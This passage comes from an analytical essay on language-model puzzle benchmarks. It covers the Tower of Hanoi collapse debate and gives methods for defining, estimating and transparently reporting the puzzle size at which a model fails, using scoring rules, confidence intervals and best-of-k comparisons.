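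The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds because the boat holds four. One pair can make every trip, taking the other pairs across one at a time. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, so no rule comes into play. The solution repeats this pattern for 197 moves, 99 over and 98 back. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that larger puzzles are not necessarily harder for a model, which is true here, but mainly because the boat is larger too. They also say that puzzles with more than 5 pairs and a boat for three have more solutions, although by their own criterion such puzzles have none.

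A model's ability to write the 197 ferry moves without a mistake is still useful evidence that it doesn't fail at 255 Tower of Hanoi moves simply because the list is long. Each ferry trip repeats the previous one with a new name, while a Tower of Hanoi move depends on where every disk is at that point.

### A smaller point about Blocks World

Lawsen criticised the instruction in the Blocks World prompt to find the minimum sequence of moves. The Checker Jumping prompt included the same instruction. The prompts printed in the revised paper leave out the word "minimum".

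It isn't certain which wording each model received. In another transcript from the paper, Claude quotes an instruction to "find the minimum sequence of moves" for a 2-disk Tower of Hanoi, but the printed prompt doesn't include that instruction. Claude also noticed that the goal description was garbled, guessed what it should have been, and confirmed the same three-move solution six times. The wording hardly matters for the Tower of Hanoi, because the standard method already gives the shortest solution.

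### Asking for a program instead of moves

Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, to test whether they knew the method without making them write out every move. The complete list would have 32,767 moves and take about 330,000 tokens, five times Apple's limit. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, answered in under 5,000 tokens with what he calls very high accuracy. He doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate, and he says in a footnote that he could not afford enough trials for a reliable estimate.

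Asking a model for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi would be a different test from asking it for the moves, even with more trials. The original task requires the model to keep track of the disks through hundreds of moves, but a computer does that work when it runs the program. The recursive program is a standard programming exercise of about ten lines, and its text is the same for 3 disks as for 15. A model that has memorised it can solve every size, so its accuracy would not fall as disks are added.

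Whether a program is a fair substitute for a list of moves depends on the claim being tested. A correct program is decent evidence that a model understands how the puzzle works, and much better evidence than a list that goes wrong at move 40. Asking for a program also matches how a person would use such a model, since nobody needs one to write out 32,767 moves. But Shojaee and colleagues also made a claim about carrying out exact steps, which a correct program does not refute. In both Lawsen's experiment and their own, which supplied the method in the prompt, the models had the method but failed to execute it.

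A harder version of the program test could distinguish understanding from recall. The test could require a program that works from any legal arrangement of disks, or it could forbid moves between two of the pegs. The textbook program would then give wrong answers, and the simulator could check the output for any number of disks.

### Solving the puzzle in smaller pieces

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the obstacle by letting Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time. They used 3 to 10 disks, with 10 attempts at each size. In each request, they gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next request started from where those moves ended. The success rate still fell as disks were added, and from about 8 disks the model failed consistently.

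This is good evidence against the output limit as the cause, because no single response had to be long. It is weaker evidence against accumulating mistakes. All 255 moves still have to be right, and if each has the same chance of being wrong, splitting them across thirty responses doesn't change the chance of getting them all right. The comparison with Apple's results is also weak, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare Gemini with different models, Claude and R1, whose scores they estimated by eye from the published plots. They report no run in which Gemini wrote the whole list at once, so their data can't show whether working in pieces helped it.

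In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and could see each other's latest moves. They did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal.

Su and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a test that removed two more possible causes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, made one move at a time through software that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models didn't have to remember where the disks were. Accuracy collapsed with fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole list of moves at once. With 8 disks, a model that returned to an earlier position made the same move again about 40% of the time.

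Strict scoring doesn't explain this failure. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved from every legal position, so a wrong move in this set-up only adds a few extra moves. A model with a 1% error rate and a sound method should recover and finish. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole list at once lets a model reproduce solutions from its training data, and that this stops working when it has to choose each move based on the current position. Their evidence is limited to two models and one puzzle, with no repeated runs, but looping also appeared in Gemini's two-copy test.

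### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and accepted only completely valid solutions. The models tested include GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking, all considerably stronger than the ones Apple tested. The paper again reports high accuracy on small puzzles, followed by an abrupt drop as the puzzles grow, often of more than 50 percentage points.

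They interpret an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on superficial patterns, and expect real reasoning to decline gradually. But their description of the Tower of Hanoi includes the formula for accumulating independent errors, which produces an abrupt drop even when the error rate per move is constant. They place the collapse at the puzzle size where accuracy falls most steeply, which is between 7 and 8 disks on the constant-error curve for R1. By this definition, a model would have a "collapse threshold" even if its error rate per move never rose.

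These models all date from 2025. No Tower of Hanoi curve seems to have been published for any model released in 2026, so the size at which current models fail is unknown. Results on other long tasks suggest that this size has changed. GPT-5's result in the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. A model that made Tower of Hanoi moves that reliably would solve 8 disks 97% of the time and 12 disks about two times in three. Adding numbers is a different task, so these figures show only how far the limit could shift without any change in the scoring.

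### How much of the collapse comes from scoring

The scoring fully explains the zeros at the far end of two of Apple's curves, where the Tower of Hanoi solutions could not fit within the output limit and the river crossings had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have removed both. The scoring also explains much of the steepness of the Tower of Hanoi curve, because each extra disk doubles the length of the list of moves that has to be perfect.

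The scoring can't account for the wrong moves. They came early in the list, in answers that needed a small part of the available tokens, and they continued when other researchers shortened the responses. Claude's became more frequent in longer puzzles, which a fixed error rate can't explain. The failures on River Crossing with 3 pairs are the strongest evidence against the models Apple tested, because the puzzle is short, solvable and easy to check, and no reasonable scoring rule would have given those answers a high mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same puzzle, so this was a weakness of particular models and not of reasoning models as a group.

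The remaining dispute is mostly over the definition of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues count writing out the moves as part of it, while Lawsen treats it as typing. Someone who needs a model to follow a long procedure without supervision has reason to side with Shojaee and colleagues, since an agent that knows the procedure but makes a mistake at step 40 has still failed. The scores are of little use for judging whether the model could work out the procedure.

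## Finding and reporting the size at which a model fails

Researchers often describe the puzzle size at which a model fails in words. Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse to near zero, and Lin and colleagues write that most models struggle once a puzzle has more than ten million possible grids. Two readers of the same curve could place a collapse or a struggle at different sizes. Other people can check the limit only if the report states the score below which a model counts as failing. The choice of that score can change the reported limit as much as the choice of scoring rule.

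### Where to put the threshold

Three definitions are easy to state precisely:

- the 50% crossing, where the score falls through 50%;
- the first size at which the score is below 5%;
- the first size at which the model solves nothing.

The 50% crossing is the size at which the model becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. At a score below 5%, the model rarely succeeds, even for a user who can check its answers and discard the wrong ones. A size with no successes is closest to what people mean when they say a model can't solve a puzzle, but a single solved puzzle at that size would change the reported limit.

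The table applies all three definitions to whole-solution accuracy in Lin and colleagues' four groups of house puzzles.

| Model | Falls below 50% | Falls below 5% | Solves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium | Large | not reached |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Medium | Large | X-Large |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Medium | Large | Large |
| GPT-4o mini | Medium | Medium | Large |

All four models have the same limit at the 50% level. They differ at the other two levels, but GPT-4o scores above zero in the X-Large group only because it solved one puzzle out of 200.

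Someone who needs the model to be right almost every time needs a stricter threshold than any of these, such as the size at which accuracy falls below 95% or 99%. That size will usually be much smaller.

### One set of responses, five results

The numbers in this example are invented. A model attempts 100 puzzles at each of five sizes, once per puzzle, and its readable wrong answers have 70% of their cells correct.

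| Size | Correct | Wrong | Malformed | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 70 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 42 | 20 | 10 | 28 |
| 7 | 18 | 20 | 14 | 48 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 62 |

Under strict scoring, which counts everything except a correct solution as a failure, accuracy is 70% at size 5 and 42% at size 6. A straight line between those two points passes 50% at

5 + (70 − 50) / (70 − 42) = 5.7.

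The next table repeats the calculation under four other rules, with scores rounded to whole percentages.

| Rule | Formula | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 | Size 7 | Size 8 | 50% crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | correct / 100 | 90 | 70 | 42 | 18 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Malformed answers left out | correct / (100 − malformed) | 92 | 74 | 47 | 21 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Cells, with malformed and truncated answers at zero | (correct + 0.7 × wrong) / 100 | 94 | 80 | 56 | 32 | 15 | 6.25 |
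| Readable, finished answers only | correct / (correct + wrong) | 94 | 83 | 68 | 47 | 20 | 6.9 |
| Cells in readable, finished answers | (correct + 0.7 × wrong) / (correct + wrong) | 98 | 95 | 90 | 84 | 76 | never |

Decimal sizes such as 5.7 are useful for comparing rules or models, although no actual puzzle has that size. An author who reports only whole sizes would say that the model fails at size 6 under the first two rules and at size 7 under the next two.

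The strict result supports the claim that, with this format and output limit, the model returns a correct solution to half of the puzzles at about size 5.7. It doesn't show why the model failed on the other half.

Leaving out malformed answers has the same effect as counting 4.7 of the 10 malformed answers at size 6 as correct. An author who wants to report 5.9 as the threshold with perfect parsing should first read those 10 answers and count the correct solutions.

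The cell score crosses 50% at size 6.25, where the model gets half the cells right in the average puzzle, before any correction for guessing. This is not the size at which the model solves half the puzzles. At size 6 the cell score is still 56%, but the model solves only 42 puzzles, and partly correct grids supply the other 14 points.

The crossing at 6.9 is based on a shrinking group of answers, only 38 of the 100 by size 7. The missing puzzles are usually harder, so this rule tends to put the threshold too high. If the model would have done no better on them than on the others, 6.9 is the largest size at which its whole-solution accuracy could cross 50% if there were no formatting problems or output limit. The strict result, 5.7, is the smallest, because it counts every missing answer as a failure. That threshold is therefore between the two, and these counts can't narrow it further.

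Without the assumption about the missing puzzles, the range has no upper end. If every malformed or truncated response were counted as correct, accuracy would be 94%, 86%, 80%, 80% and 84% from size 4 to size 8. It is very unlikely that all of those responses would have been correct, but only more tokens and a better parser could rule it out.

The score under the last rule never falls to 50%, and with this model it couldn't, because even a set made up entirely of wrong answers would score 70%. An author could truthfully report that cell accuracy stayed above 75% at every size without revealing that the model solved only 4 of the 100 largest puzzles.

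The effect of the threshold and the scoring rule can also depend on the shape of a model's accuracy curve. Suppose a second invented model solves 95, 90, 45, 0 and 0 puzzles at the same five sizes. Under strict scoring, it falls to 50% at size 5.9, a slightly larger size than the original model does. But it drops below 5% at size 7 instead of size 8, so the choice of threshold determines which model ranks higher.

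### How many puzzles a threshold needs

A different hundred puzzles would have given slightly different counts. At size 6, 42 successes out of 100 give a standard 95% interval of 33% to 52% for the true success rate, so the invented model may not fail at that size. The interval is 60% to 78% at size 5 and 12% to 27% at size 7. For the strict crossing, the interval is roughly 5.5 to 6.0 with 100 puzzles per size and roughly 5.2 to 6.2 with 25.

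This uncertainty matters less when comparing scoring rules, because every rule uses the same responses. Leaving out malformed answers can't lower the score, whichever puzzles the author drew.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n puzzles is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The entry for size 6 would be 42% (4.9), with the standard error in percentage points in parentheses.

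The formula breaks down at the end of a puzzle curve, where a model solves nothing. There p is zero and so is the standard error, which would imply that the true rate is known to be exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to the formula for this reason in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large samples.) In simulated tests with a known true accuracy, they found that the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and the error was larger in smaller samples. They recommend the Wilson interval, used above for size 6, or a simple Bayesian one, both of which are available in standard software.

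For a size with no successes, the upper limit is easy to calculate. If the true success rate is r, the chance of failing n puzzles in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Puzzles, all failed | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds, calculated with a method that Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious in general. The choice of method makes little difference here. For 25 failures, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 13.3% with Wilson's method, 13.7% with the cautious method and 13.2% with the Bayesian method.

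It takes 59 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 5%. ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles of each size, so even failing all 40 can't establish that. Its X-Large group has 200 puzzles, which is enough, but it mixes five sizes. Bowyer and colleagues advise treating the parts of a benchmark separately, since the total number of questions is a poor guide to the precision of each part.

The first size with no success is a worse measure of the limit because it depends on how many puzzles are tried at each size. If the true success rate at size 8 is 4%, a model has a 36% chance of solving none of 25 puzzles, a 20% chance with 40 and less than 2% with 100. Testing the same model on more puzzles per size therefore tends to raise its reported limit.

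A threshold defined as the first size below 50% can put the failure at too small a size when the accuracy curve is nearly flat. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 55% at three sizes in a row, with 40 puzzles at each. The model has about an even chance of scoring below 50% for at least one of those sizes. An author can avoid some of these errors by requiring the score to stay below 50% at all larger sizes, or by fitting one smooth curve to all the results.

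The score also depends on whether the attempts use different puzzles. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes in its AI 800-3 report (2026) between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population the questions came from. A claim about 4×4 house puzzles in general is about the population. If a model always solves 42% of such puzzles and never solves the others, it will score either 100% or 0% on 100 attempts at one puzzle, but about 42% on 100 different puzzles. Apple's 25 attempts at each Tower of Hanoi size all used one puzzle, which is reasonable because the standard version has only one starting position per size, but the same design would work poorly for house puzzles.

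An author can also learn more from the same number of puzzles by choosing their sizes well. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that the most informative test items for a model are those it passes about half the time. They use the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of success, p, depends only on the difference between the tested model's ability and the item's difficulty. The information from one attempt is then proportional to p(1 − p). In the invented set, where accuracy at size 4 is 90%, a size-4 puzzle gives about a third as much information as a puzzle the model solves half the time, and a size-8 puzzle gives less than a sixth.

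Moving the 200 puzzles at sizes 4 and 8 to sizes 5 and 6 would narrow the interval around the strict crossing from about ±0.26 to ±0.19, but it would leave the author unable to say where accuracy falls below 5%. Wang, Yu and Zhang tested their method on refusals, following instructions and resistance to flattery, not puzzles. Their approach is harder to apply in those areas because they have to search for items of the right difficulty, while a puzzle generator can produce as many as the author wants.

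### Best-of-k scoring

So far the model has had one attempt at each puzzle. Under best-of-k scoring, also called pass@k, the model makes k attempts and the puzzle counts as solved if any of them is correct. How far this moves the threshold depends on whether the model fails the same puzzles every time.

If every puzzle of a given size has the same chance p of success on each attempt, the share solved within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the invented set, three attempts would raise strict accuracy from 42% to 80% at size 6 and from 18% to 45% at size 7. The size at which accuracy crosses 50% would move from 5.7 to 6.9. With 128 attempts, the model would solve more than 99% even at size 8, leaving no threshold to report. If instead the model always solves the same 42 puzzles at size 6 and always fails the rest, extra attempts would not raise its accuracy at that size.

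Lin and colleagues' results for GPT-4o fall between the two. All the figures are whole-solution accuracy in per cent.

| Scoring | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |
| Majority vote, 128 samples | 84.7 | 32.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| Best of 32 | 98.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 | 2.5 | 60.3 |
| Best of 128 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 69.1 |

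With one run, GPT-4o scores below 50% in the Medium group. With the best of 128 runs, it scores well above 50% in that group and falls two puzzles short of 50% in the Large group. The same model's overall score more than doubles.

If GPT-4o had the same 2.5% chance of solving every Large puzzle on each attempt, it would have solved 96% of them within 128 attempts. Even at about 1%, the lowest rate compatible with the single run, it would have solved 75%. It solved 49%, so there must be many Large puzzles that it almost never solves. The comparison is approximate because the single run used settings that remove randomness and the 128 samples did not.

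Unlike best-of-k, majority voting doesn't assume that someone can recognise the correct answer. Lin and colleagues counted how often each value appeared in each cell across the samples, then chose the grid whose values were the most common overall. This raised accuracy only to 37.6%, no better than the 38.0% they got with 32 samples, and the threshold stayed in the Medium group. Using a separate model trained to rate answers to choose the grid did worse, at 33.9% with 32 samples. GPT-4o often produced the right grid with nothing to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

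Puzzle answers, however, are easier to check than answers to most questions. Anyone with a rule checker can test each grid against the clues and keep the one that passes, so best-of-k accuracy is achievable in practice. But a person who has the clues in a form a program can test could also give them to a solver and skip the model.

The o1 result shows why the number of attempts belongs next to the score. Lin and colleagues took "the best result" of three runs, which could mean two things. If they kept the run with the highest total, chance alone would add about one percentage point at most to o1's 81.0%. If they counted a puzzle as solved when any of the three runs solved it, the effect could be far larger. In the extreme case, where o1 had the same chance of solving every puzzle on each attempt, 81.0% after three attempts would correspond to only 43% after one. In the Large group, its 78.0%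 would correspond to 40%, which would move its failure threshold from the X-Large group to the Large group. The true effect would be smaller, because some puzzles are much easier than others, but o1 led DeepSeek-R1, which had one attempt, by only 2.3 points.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to proposed NIST guidance, argues that a single run can't distinguish a model that always fails on the same tasks from an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably. Suppose two models each solve 42% of size-6 puzzles, and each gets three attempts at every puzzle. A model that always solves the same puzzles will succeed on all three attempts for 42% of them, while a model with a 42% chance on every puzzle will do so for only about 7%. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models and want NIST to make repeated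 runs a basic requirement.

Their argument for repeated runs is convincing for measuring consistency, but repeated runs are an inefficient way to locate a threshold. For the same number of responses, new puzzles give a more precise estimate of accuracy at each size, because they average over differences between puzzles as well as between attempts. A generator can produce new puzzles with no extra work. An author could use one attempt per puzzle to plot the accuracy curve, then repeat a small sample, perhaps 20 puzzles near the threshold, to see whether the model fails the same ones each time.

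### A procedure for reporting a limit

Two official documents cover much of what a benchmark author should do. NIST published a draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, issued its own guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). The Network's guidance builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. Neither document is specific to puzzles, so the steps below adapt their advice to puzzle benchmarks.

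1. Fix the rule before testing. The author should write down the threshold, the score, the treatment of malformed and truncated responses, and the number of attempts per puzzle. The Network recommends this kind of advance commitment, known as preregistration, and says that the way an author combines several attempts affects what the test measures. An author who chooses after seeing the results can pick 5.7 to show that a model is weak or 6.9 to show that it is strong.

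2. Check the puzzles and the scoring program. A solver should confirm that each puzzle has a solution, and that it has only one if the program compares answers with a stored grid. This would have caught the impossible river crossings in Apple's first version. The author should then put known solutions through the whole scoring process, along with deliberately wrong answers and correct ones in unusual formats. The Network also asks evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. A random sample may contain very few malformed responses, so it is better to sample each outcome separately. The invented set has only 50 malformed responses, few enough for one person to read them all.

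3. Set the output limit from pilot runs. These should use the largest puzzles and a generous limit, because a truncated response shows only that the model needed more tokens, not how many more. If none of 59 pilot responses at a given size hits the limit, the true truncation rate there is probably below 5%. The Network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes to adjust a test on the same questions that produce the final result. It suggests 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final score. A puzzle author doesn't need to give up any questions, because the generator can make a new set for the final test.

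Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider a benchmark's ranking to be a family of rankings, one for each limit, and want authors to report it that way, so even one well-chosen limit would not satisfy them. Running every model at seven limits, as they did, is expensive. Rerunning only the sizes near the crossing at twice the limit would cost much less and would show whether the threshold moves.

4. Publish the four outcome counts for each size. The invented set needs only 20 numbers, and readers can use them to recalculate whole-solution accuracy under any treatment of malformed and truncated responses. The invented model's overall truncation rate of 30% would hide the rise from 2% at size 4 to 62% at size 8. The Network likewise advises evaluators to sort failures into categories, including formatting errors, and track them across runs.

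5. Report whole-solution accuracy with an interval, and put one partial score next to it. The author should explain why that partial score suits the puzzle and give its chance level. Cell accuracy could suit a house puzzle, and progress before the first error a list of moves. The Network asks for a clear reason for each measure, linked to what the test is supposed to measure. Reporting five partial scores without a reason invites readers to pick whichever they like best.

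6. Score the same responses again under the main alternatives, and report how far the threshold moves. If it stays at the same size, the author can state the limit without much qualification. If it moves, the rule has to be part of the claim. For the invented model, a fair statement would be: "With one attempt per puzzle, and with malformed and truncated answers counted as failures, accuracy fell below 50% at about size 5.7 (95% interval 5.5 to 6.0). Among readable, finished answers, it did so at 6.9." The NIST draft has a section on qualifying claims in this way, which the Princeton researchers support.

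7. Release the raw outputs. Counts don't let anyone test a new parser or a different partial score, but the original text does. The Network advises evaluators to keep complete logs, with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. The files should also include the stop reason and the token count for each response. The Princeton comment quotes the NIST draft's advice to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and strongly supports its suggestion to release transcripts.

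The main argument against releasing everything is that future models may train on it. The Network notes that keeping questions and answers private reduces this risk. For generated puzzles, it is easier to publish the old set with its outputs and use new puzzles in the next round of testing.
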